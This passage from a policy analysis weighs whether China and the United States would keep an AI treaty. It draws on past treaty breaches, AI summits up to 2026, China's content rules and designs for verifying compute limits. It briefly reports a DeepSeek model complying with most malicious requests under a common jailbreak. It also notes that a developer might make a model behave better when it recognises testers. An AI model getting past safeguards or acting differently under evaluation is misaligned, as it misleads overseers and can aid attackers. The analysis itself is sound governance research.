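The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, ratified it in 1975, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

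In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention has no inspectors. A formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The official story lasted for more than a decade and persuaded some Western scientists. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson and colleagues (1994) visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

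The Soviet Union behaved very differently under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty allowed American inspectors into Soviet missile sites, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under it while Biopreparat was still operating.

The two treaties differed in more than inspections. The Soviet leadership may have cared less about keeping the missiles, and a missile is much harder to hide than a laboratory. But a general judgement of whether the Soviet government kept its word would have been wrong about one of the treaties.

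### Inspectors at China's nuclear plants

China has accepted foreign inspectors in its civil nuclear industry for decades. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States may keep nuclear weapons and do not have to accept inspections. All five have still agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect some civil facilities.

China's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been in force since 1989. China provides a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the nuclear material on site to check that none is missing. In 2002 China became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information, mainly about China's nuclear dealings with countries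 that have no nuclear weapons. Each year the IAEA has concluded that nuclear material at the selected facilities in the five states stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow.

These inspections work, and they show that Beijing does not object to foreign inspectors in principle. But the agreement is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. China decides which facilities to list and may withdraw material from safeguards. It also has separate military facilities, so it has almost no reason to cheat at the civil plants it has opened to inspection.

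China has also become less transparent where disclosure was voluntary. Until 2017 it sent the IAEA annual figures for its stocks of civil plutonium, which can be used in weapons. It then stopped, while building reactors and reprocessing plants that could produce more. This broke no treaty, but other countries lost the information as it was becoming more important to them. A promise to publish information about AI models could fail in the same way if China were free to stop.

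### Breaches and withdrawals by democracies

Democracies break treaties as well. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, which reports that 83% of the torture convention's members violate some part of it in an average year and 42% do so systematically. Dictatorships alone could not account for a share that high.

The United States ratified the torture convention in 1994. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them, according to a 2014 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee. The techniques included waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Government lawyers had advised that these methods were not torture, a view that later administrations rejected. This was a central violation, since senior officials approved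 the programme and kept it secret.

*The Washington Post* revealed the prisons in 2005, about three years after the first one opened. By contrast, 17 years passed between the Soviet Union's ratification of the Biological Weapons Convention and Yeltsin's admission. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but these support the idea that a free press and an independent legislature make secret violations harder to sustain. But they did not guarantee punishment. The Justice Department closed its last investigations into the deaths of CIA detainees in 2012 without bringing charges.

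Democracies have cheated on arms and trade agreements too. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty let countries convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Downs and colleagues note that two American carriers were closer to 36,000 tons, although the United States claimed an extra allowance for protection against air and submarine attack. Japan broke the treaty more seriously and often secretly. After the Second World War, the United States, Canada and the European Community used trade restrictions or subsidies that violated GATT.

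More often, a democracy leaves an agreement. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2012, when its emissions were far above its target. Fairley and colleagues list American withdrawals from the World Health Organization, the Paris climate agreement and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. When the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

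An open withdrawal is less deceptive than a secret violation, and it gives other countries a chance to respond. But it can do just as much damage to a country that has already given up something it cannot easily recover. China would have reason to fear that a new American president might abandon an AI agreement, even if the United States enforced its own laws fairly.

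## What the record of AI talks shows

China has not joined any agreement that limits the AI systems it may build, so it has no record of keeping or breaking one. Since 2023 it has endorsed statements of principle, opened talks with the United States and founded an international organisation, but none of these steps has given outsiders anything to inspect.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It gave developers the main responsibility for testing their models. The declaration is not legally binding and includes no way to check whether anyone follows it. It mentions national legal frameworks only as a reason countries might classify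 risks differently.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing new models before release. China's absence from the group does not show that it opposed outside testing, because the British government had reserved some sessions for like-minded countries.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions.

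That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is clear, but neither country can see inside the other's command system to check that it is kept. It is also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because both men probably meant to keep humans in control anyway. A leader who let a machine launch missiles would give up personal control of the country's most powerful weapons. If China keeps the promise, that will be weak evidence that it would accept a limit it disliked.

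### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi have met three times this year amid deep suspicion. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials from the two countries discussed AI in September during economic and trade consultations.

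Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference in terms hardly matters for a reporting channel, but a binding limit would need one definition of the systems it covered.

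The channel could be useful if an AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers abroad. But it depends on each government to report its own accidents, and a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing one. Public statements do not explain who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

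Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods would help each country test its own models but would not let either see the other's results.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and later the launch of a "major military operation". The broadest version could cover an AI system that picks a single target, while the narrowest might cover only the order to start a campaign.

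China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention military AI or inspection. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing chose not to publicise, but without an agreed text it would be hard to accuse either side of a breach.

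Trump opposed international limits more openly than Xi did. In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's appeals may be sincere, but as long as Washington refuses global rules, Beijing can call for them without having to say which ones it would accept.

### Wider forums

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and planned its first session for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue covers only non-military AI. Its co-chairs write a non-binding summary of the discussion.

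The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, has a firmer legal basis. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to establish it on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organisation aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua mentions no limits on AI systems and no inspections, so the treaty may be binding but require very little.

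Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That initiative stresses respect for national sovereignty, a principle Beijing could use to keep foreign inspectors out.

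Britain's proposed Manchester Compact comes closer to the subject of inspection. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 countries to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
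- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Xi has already endorsed something close to the first of these. The third could be a much bigger step for China, depending on who counts as independent. A Chinese state laboratory that tested Chinese models might satisfy Beijing but not Washington. Because the guardrail concerns companies, it might not cover a military project. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

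| Talks | Result | Legally binding? | Outside checks | China's position on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Shared statement of risks | No | None | Endorsed testing by developers; not in the joint testing group |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint statement | No | None | None made public |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | No | None | None made public |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | No | None; each side reports its own incidents | None made public |
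| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Calls for human control; disputed scope | No | None | Not mentioned in China's account |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion and summaries | No | None | No inspection on the agenda |
| WAICO, July 2026 | New organisation | Yes, but with no reported limits on AI | None reported | Not mentioned in Xinhua's reports |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal | Not yet agreed | Independent checks on developers | Not yet known |

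Nobody appears to have made China a formal offer on inspection, so its silence on the subject is not a refusal. Chinese and foreign experts discussed technical verification in Shanghai in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, but they were not negotiating for their governments.

### Three views of China's domestic rules

Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions China's AI content rules. American officials may have considered the rules in private, but there is no public sign that anyone at these talks offered or accepted them as evidence of China's reliability. The argument over what the rules prove has been mostly among researchers, advisers and Chinese officials.

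Some see the rules as evidence that China has the will and the capacity to govern AI. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, argued in *Time* in August 2025 that China was taking AI safety seriously. He cited its compulsory safety assessments for generative AI and the removal of more than 3,500 AI products.

Chinese officials make a similar case. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to the brakes that allow a driver to accelerate with confidence. China's 2022 position paper on AI ethics, submitted to the UN, based its recommendations partly on China's own policies. State media often describe the Interim Measures as the world's first regulation specifically for generative AI. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who advises China's State Council, has promoted "agile governance", in which officials issue rules quickly and revise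 them as the technology changes.

Neither the chatbots held back in 2023 nor the 3,500 products from the 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI tools are good evidence that officials would stop a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The best argument that they would is the economic cost of holding back chatbots when Chinese companies were racing to catch up with ChatGPT. A government that cared only about growth would have let them launch, but Beijing held them back to control information.

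Others see the rules mainly as tools of information control. Chen takes this view of their effect on speech, though he writes about free expression, not treaties. The strongest support for this view is the list of 31 risks that companies have to test for under China's standard for generative AI. The risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A model could pass the tests by refusing to criticise the party and still give an attacker dangerous help.

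Tests of DeepSeek fit this argument. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one of the company's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8%. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, and it tested only one Chinese company's models, which are now old. Even so, a gap that large suggests passing China's content tests does not make a model safe in other ways.

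A third group thinks the rules are evidence only of a state's capacity to regulate AI. Sheehan comes closest to this view. He argues that China can reuse its registry, pre-release tests and technical standards for other purposes. Under a treaty on dangerous AI, it could use them to demand test results from developers and block unsafe releases.

This is the most convincing of the three views, but the capacity has gaps. Because the Interim Measures exempt in-house AI, regulators could miss a powerful model that a company never released. The CAC's experience is also mainly with content. Judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon takes different expertise, most of which in China is in research institutes.

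### Promises about dangerous AI

China's will to control dangerous AI should be easier to judge from measures that target such AI directly. The best-known is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the most detailed account of it.

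CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Some of them have worried publicly about catastrophic risks for years, and the network's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause catastrophe. But its main job is to represent China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it did not test models itself or impose binding requirements on developers. AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that it had no staff or budget of its own.

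A party decision in 2024 had called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a body that would test Chinese models. The result, CnAISDA, was more modest. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. They also see signs that CnAISDA's experts may be influencing Xi, so the body could still prepare the way for regulation.

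Some of CnAISDA's members test models for answers that harm China's national image and for help with making dangerous chemicals. In July 2025 one of them, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework with Concordia AI for managing the risks of advanced AI. The two also published risk evaluations of Chinese and foreign models, for which the laboratory used software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers can do such work, but a laboratory that publishes a worrying result cannot force a company to withdraw its model.

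Chinese companies have also made promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely resembled those made by AI companies from around the world at a summit in Seoul that May. CnAISDA organised a second, slightly expanded round in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not take part, and AI Frontiers does not explain why. Compliance with the Seoul commitments was uneven worldwide, and AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

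The government's guidance has become more specific. In September 2025 a standards committee that works under the CAC's direction published version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers the loss of human control over AI and the risk that AI could help people acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The document is evidence that Chinese officials worry about more than political speech. But because it is guidance, a company faces no penalty simply for ignoring it.

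None of these measures appears to be enforced the way the content rules are. The CAC's September 2026 notice, for example, includes no case of a developer that failed to control a dangerous capability. Regulators may raise such matters with companies privately, but the public record shows Beijing enforcing its content rules while asking companies to address catastrophic risk voluntarily.

A regulator's decision to delay a major Chinese model because it failed a test for dangerous capabilities would be better evidence. Beijing would have to give up something it values to block a release by Alibaba or DeepSeek, and its interest in censorship would not explain the decision.

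### How other governments compare

The United States does not do well on the same test. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But a state cannot make treaties for the country, and in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

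Washington enforces export controls on AI chips even though they cost American companies sales, which shows that it can accept economic losses to control AI. In November 2026 it further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. But the purpose of these controls is to keep the United States ahead, and Bessent has said that American laboratories need to maintain their lead. To Beijing, the controls would be weak evidence that Washington would restrain itself, just as China's censorship is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a limit on AI.

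The EU has the strongest domestic rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems and giving existing AI tools more time to mark synthetic content. The EU also gives up less by regulating than it might seem, because most of the companies that build the largest models are American or Chinese.

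Britain plans to seek international agreement on AI safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is defensible, since a country that acts alone may drive developers elsewhere. But it means Britain is proposing independent checks before it has a dedicated law to require them at home.

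China therefore requires stricter checks before a chatbot's release than the United States or Britain does, although it designed them mostly to control content. If a negotiator rejected China as a treaty partner because its domestic rules do not control dangerous capabilities, the same standard would rule out the United States.

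## What verification designs can and cannot replace

If domestic rules are poor evidence that China or the United States would keep an AI treaty, each will want to check the other's conduct for itself. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, most of which focus on the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Building a leading model takes thousands of these chips, which draw a lot of electricity and come from only a few factories. They are therefore much easier to count than copies of a model, which somebody could carry on a hard drive.

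Good verification would make a treaty less dependent on the inspected country's own regulators, courts and inspectors, but all the main designs still depend on that country for something.

### Three designs

The simplest design relies on inspectors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check each other if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Each country would report its data centres and keep a register of the chips in each one. Foreign inspectors would check that a random sample of the registered chips was there and install cameras to make sure none left the site.

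Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are doing, so the operator would log their work, and inspectors would re-run part of it on computers that both countries trusted. These computers would report only whether the results matched, so the inspectors would not see the developer's code. If the results did match, the log would probably be accurate. But nobody has yet built a facility that both governments would trust. A cruder option is to limit the data connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups would exchange data too slowly to train a large model together efficiently.

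Scher and Thiergart conclude that access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once, whereas chips that reliably report their own location are at least two years away. But the host must first let the inspectors in and give them an honest list of sites.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks, each meant to give separate evidence of a violation:

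- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The developer would declare its models, training data and code, and the technical layers would test whether the declarations were true. Inspectors would not take copies away. In one version, the inspectors would control a small set of secure computers and the host would control what information left them, which would be little more than a pass or fail result.

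Several layers of verification are useful only if together they cover every way of cheating. Suppose a scheme had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre, so the scheme's chance of catching the government would be about 20%.

The three technical layers need much more research before they could resist a determined state, but the three that rely on people could start sooner. Hundreds of employees work on a large model (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini), and any of them might reveal a violation. This safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

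Whistleblowing also depends heavily on the host country. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant employees to a building the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. The inspectors could protect the conversation, but the employee would then go home to a country where the police might be looking for the source of the leak. The proposal includes asylum as a possible incentive, but that may be little comfort to someone whose family stays behind.

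A third design would build the checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors the chip's activity. The chip's owner could then prove, without revealing the model, that a training run had stayed below a limit. If rival governments could not agree on a processor, each could supply its own, and the device would lock whenever the processors' results differed.

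An international body would keep a register of the devices, inspect random sites for tampering and test perhaps one in every thousand new devices. If somebody had sabotaged 1,000 of the new devices, the sample would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one of them.

The third design would depend more on the host's regulators if the security processor only reported on the chip than if it blocked forbidden work. The owner could stop the reports at any time, and somebody would then have to respond. A processor that blocked forbidden work would keep doing so even after a thief or a government had moved the chip to a secret site. Neither version would help with chips that never received the processor. To find those, the international body would start from companies' records, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a government might press companies to falsify them.

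### What is ready now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Physical inspection and coarse monitoring of electricity use are deployable now. A treaty would most need meters inside chips, mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches, but all three need more research.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip-level controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2027, they would be in general use between 2032 and 2035. A treaty signed before then would rely mostly on declarations and human inspectors, so the host's cooperation would matter most in the treaty's early years.

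Democracies do not have a better system ready. The EU places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but relies on them to report the figure. Ansari found no independent technical way to check such reports in the EU, the United States or Britain.

Off-switches also raise a political problem, because whoever could disable another country's chips would have enormous power over it. Ansari expects many states to refuse them. A treaty could require several governments to agree before anyone used an off-switch, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

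### Sites that nobody declares

The hardest problem is finding chips outside the system. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and judged that this search would fail first as treaties tried to control smaller amounts of computing power. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

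The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried to conceal them, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites than public research suggests.

How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The proposals that name a figure would ban training runs above somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 calculations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's maximum. The time needed to reach a limit is:

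limit ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

A site with 10,000 chips would take nearly eight years to perform 10^27 operations, which gives other countries plenty of time to find it, but only 29 days to perform 10^25. If the limit were 10^24, a site with 1,000 chips could reach it in 29 days, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. A lower limit would cover more of the models that might be dangerous, but other countries would have to rely more on the host's own police and inspectors to find violators. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a treaty would probably have to lower its limit over time.

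### Three possible treaties

Selective domestic enforcement would do more damage to some treaties than to others.

| Treaty subject | What an outsider can observe | What an outsider cannot see without the host's help | How much selective domestic enforcement would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI content | Whether public clips carry labels, and how platforms treat a sample of them | How many clips lack labels, and whom the authorities penalise | A great deal, because local platforms and regulators do almost all the checking |
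| Testing before release | How a released model behaves | Earlier test results, and models that a developer uses only in-house | A lot if the host's regulator runs the tests; less if outsiders test the model themselves |
| Limits on large training runs | Large data centres and their cooling equipment | What the chips are doing, and where smaller or disguised sites are | Little at sites under constant foreign monitoring; a lot where the host has to find or declare sites |

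The evidence about China's content rules is most directly relevant to a labelling treaty. If officials spared state media at home, they would probably do so under a treaty with the same enforcement duty. But such a breach would do limited harm to other countries, at least when the content stayed on Chinese platforms.

A testing treaty would be easier to check in one respect, because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Foreigners can therefore download the models and run their own tests. China could not check most leading American models this way, because their weights are not public.

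Tests after release come too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading, and they cannot show whether anyone tested the model before release. Baker and colleagues add that checking public products would miss private uses, such as a large hacking operation, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and make the model behave better for them.

A host's regulator could also pass a favoured company's model despite a bad result. To prevent this, outsiders would have to run the tests and confirm that the developer released the same model. Scher and Thiergart describe how the chip could do both without revealing the model's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic, but existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a hostile state.

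A state's record of enforcing labelling rules would be of little use for judging how it would police training runs. It would be more useful to know whether its officials had ever reported or shut down an unregistered data centre belonging to a company they wanted to succeed.

### Who chooses the sites to inspect

Suppose that 5% of a country's data centres are breaking a treaty and that inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit. If the inspectors choose 30 sites at random from a long list, they have about a 79% chance of finding at least one violator (1 − 0.95^30). If the host chooses the sites and avoids the violators, the inspectors will find none.

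| How the 30 sites are chosen | Chance of finding a violator |
|---|---|
| Inspectors choose all 30 at random | 79% |
| Inspectors choose 15 at random; the host chooses 15 clean sites | 54% |
| Inspectors choose at random, but the host has exempted most of the violators, leaving 1% of the remaining sites in breach | 26% |
| The host chooses all 30 and avoids violators | 0% |

Doubling the number of random visits to 60 would raise the chance of success from 79% to 95%, but the chance would stay at zero if the extra visits were to sites the host had chosen and all the others were too. Even one random visit, with a 5% chance of success, would be better than a hundred visits to clean sites chosen by the host. A negotiator should therefore be willing to accept fewer visits in return for control over where they take place.

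The advantage grows over time. If the same share of sites stayed in breach and inspectors made 30 random visits a year, they would have a 99% chance of finding a violator within three years. Real inspectors will miss some breaches, especially if the host has time to prepare. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding a violator in a single year would fall from 79% to 53%.

When the host government chooses which sites are inspected, the chance of detecting a breach is zero only if the government knows which sites to avoid. If a company is hiding its breach from the government, officials don't know which site to avoid, and inspectors might still find the breach at a site the officials chose. Who chooses the sites therefore matters most when the government is behind the breach or is protecting the company responsible.

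Random selection also cannot pick a site that is missing from the list. A treaty would need a second kind of visit, which inspectors could demand when intelligence or a whistleblower pointed to an undeclared site. The nuclear inspectorate has a similar arrangement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the inspectorate carries out routine inspections according to a programme and may add special ones when its information is insufficient. A host might refuse a visit to an undeclared site by claiming that the site was a military secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, which would discourage hosts from using that excuse.

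### *A Narrow Path* and Chinese politics

*A Narrow Path* is a treaty plan from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years, ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, and require licences for large models. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, licensing would start at 10^25 calculations and the ban at 10^27. National regulators, partly independent of politicians, would enforce these rules and could dissolve a company that broke them.

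A 2025 critique examined how the plan would fare under China's political economy, meaning the incentives that shape how officials and companies behave. It raised four objections and warned that enforcement there would be fragile without a major redesign, although modest revisions could deal with some of the problems.

**Regulators are not independent.** A Chinese agency cannot easily resist pressure from party leaders, local governments or state-backed companies, so it might gradually start to overlook small breaches. One of the critique's examples is Ant Group, a financial technology company whose share sale the authorities halted in 2020, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators. The case shows that politics can decide what regulators do, but here it led them to treat a powerful company more harshly. A dependent regulator might enforce a treaty more forcefully than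 an independent one if China's leaders wanted the treaty to work, but it would not stop them from breaking it.

The suggested remedy is to stop asking for an independent regulator and ask for a competent and transparent one, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where Chinese agencies work alongside international inspectors. This is sensible, but China has little reason to cheat at civil plants, so those inspections are weak evidence that competence would be enough where China would benefit from cheating. The remedy is more convincing if foreign inspectors collect their own data instead of relying on the regulator's.

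**Local governments protect local firms.** Officials want growth and prestige for their regions, and some have a favourite AI company, such as iFlytek in Anhui. They might help it soften a safety report or delay an inspection. Air-pollution readings jumped after monitoring was automated, which is good evidence that local officials mislead Beijing in this way. The critique notes that central inspection teams, which bypassed local authorities, eventually improved matters.

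More central supervision should work even better for AI, because there are far fewer large data centres than factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though this probably misses some in China. But stronger central control would also make it easier for Beijing to hide a breach of its own.

The critique also proposes offering local officials equipment and training, partly as a polite way to observe them. This could backfire if Beijing saw the trainers as spies. Openly agreed inspections that applied equally to Texas and Guizhou would avoid singling China out.

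Companies look for loopholes because competition is fierce, and few people inside a company can challenge its managers. The critique suggests using the Communist Party committees that already exist inside many firms as a check on managers. These committees could help against a company that was deceiving the government, but they answer to the party, so they probably wouldn't resist a breach it had approved. American companies also have commercial reasons to cut corners, and foreign inspectors shouldn't rely on their internal committees either.

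**National interests can change.** China has reason to cooperate while it needs foreign chips and markets. Once it can make enough of its own advanced chips, it would lose less by leaving a treaty. In the critique, the same reasoning applies to the United States, which is already ahead and might see little point in letting China catch up.

This is the most serious objection because it would remain even if every regulator were honest. The proposed remedies are sanctions for leaving and rewards for staying, such as access to chips and a share of the profits from advanced AI. Access to chips would lose its value once China no longer needed it, and American export controls have already given Beijing a strong reason to develop its own chips. Ansari thinks a few manufacturers' dominance of chip production is ending, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to last for some years yet. A continuing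 share of profits might give China a reason to stay for longer, but it would require the leading country to keep paying a rival.

Most of the critique's practical remedies would help Beijing control its companies and local officials but would do much less to help foreigners check on Beijing. These remedies could make a treaty work if China's leaders wanted it to, but the treaty would also need random foreign inspections in case the leaders changed their minds.

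### After a breach comes to light

All three designs still rely on the host state to act on a breach. Foreign inspectors may find an illegal training run, but only the host's police can lawfully enter the building, stop the work and arrest those responsible. Chips that blocked forbidden work would be a partial exception. Otherwise, other countries can only ask for an explanation, demand closer inspection, impose sanctions or abandon the treaty.

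Treaty members also have to decide whether the host government was involved in a violation. Baker and colleagues propose making governments report any breaches they discover. A government should usually notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so a prompt report would suggest that the company acted alone, and silence might suggest complicity. Silence could also mean that the regulator was incompetent, and a government that wanted to look honest could report a few companies it didn't care about.

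Random inspections would help expose that tactic. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. One way to start would be to compare the host's reports with the inspectors' findings. Suppose inspectors found ten breaches at private companies and ten similar ones at state laboratories, and the host had already reported eight of the breaches at companies but none at the laboratories. If the host were equally likely to report either kind, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.
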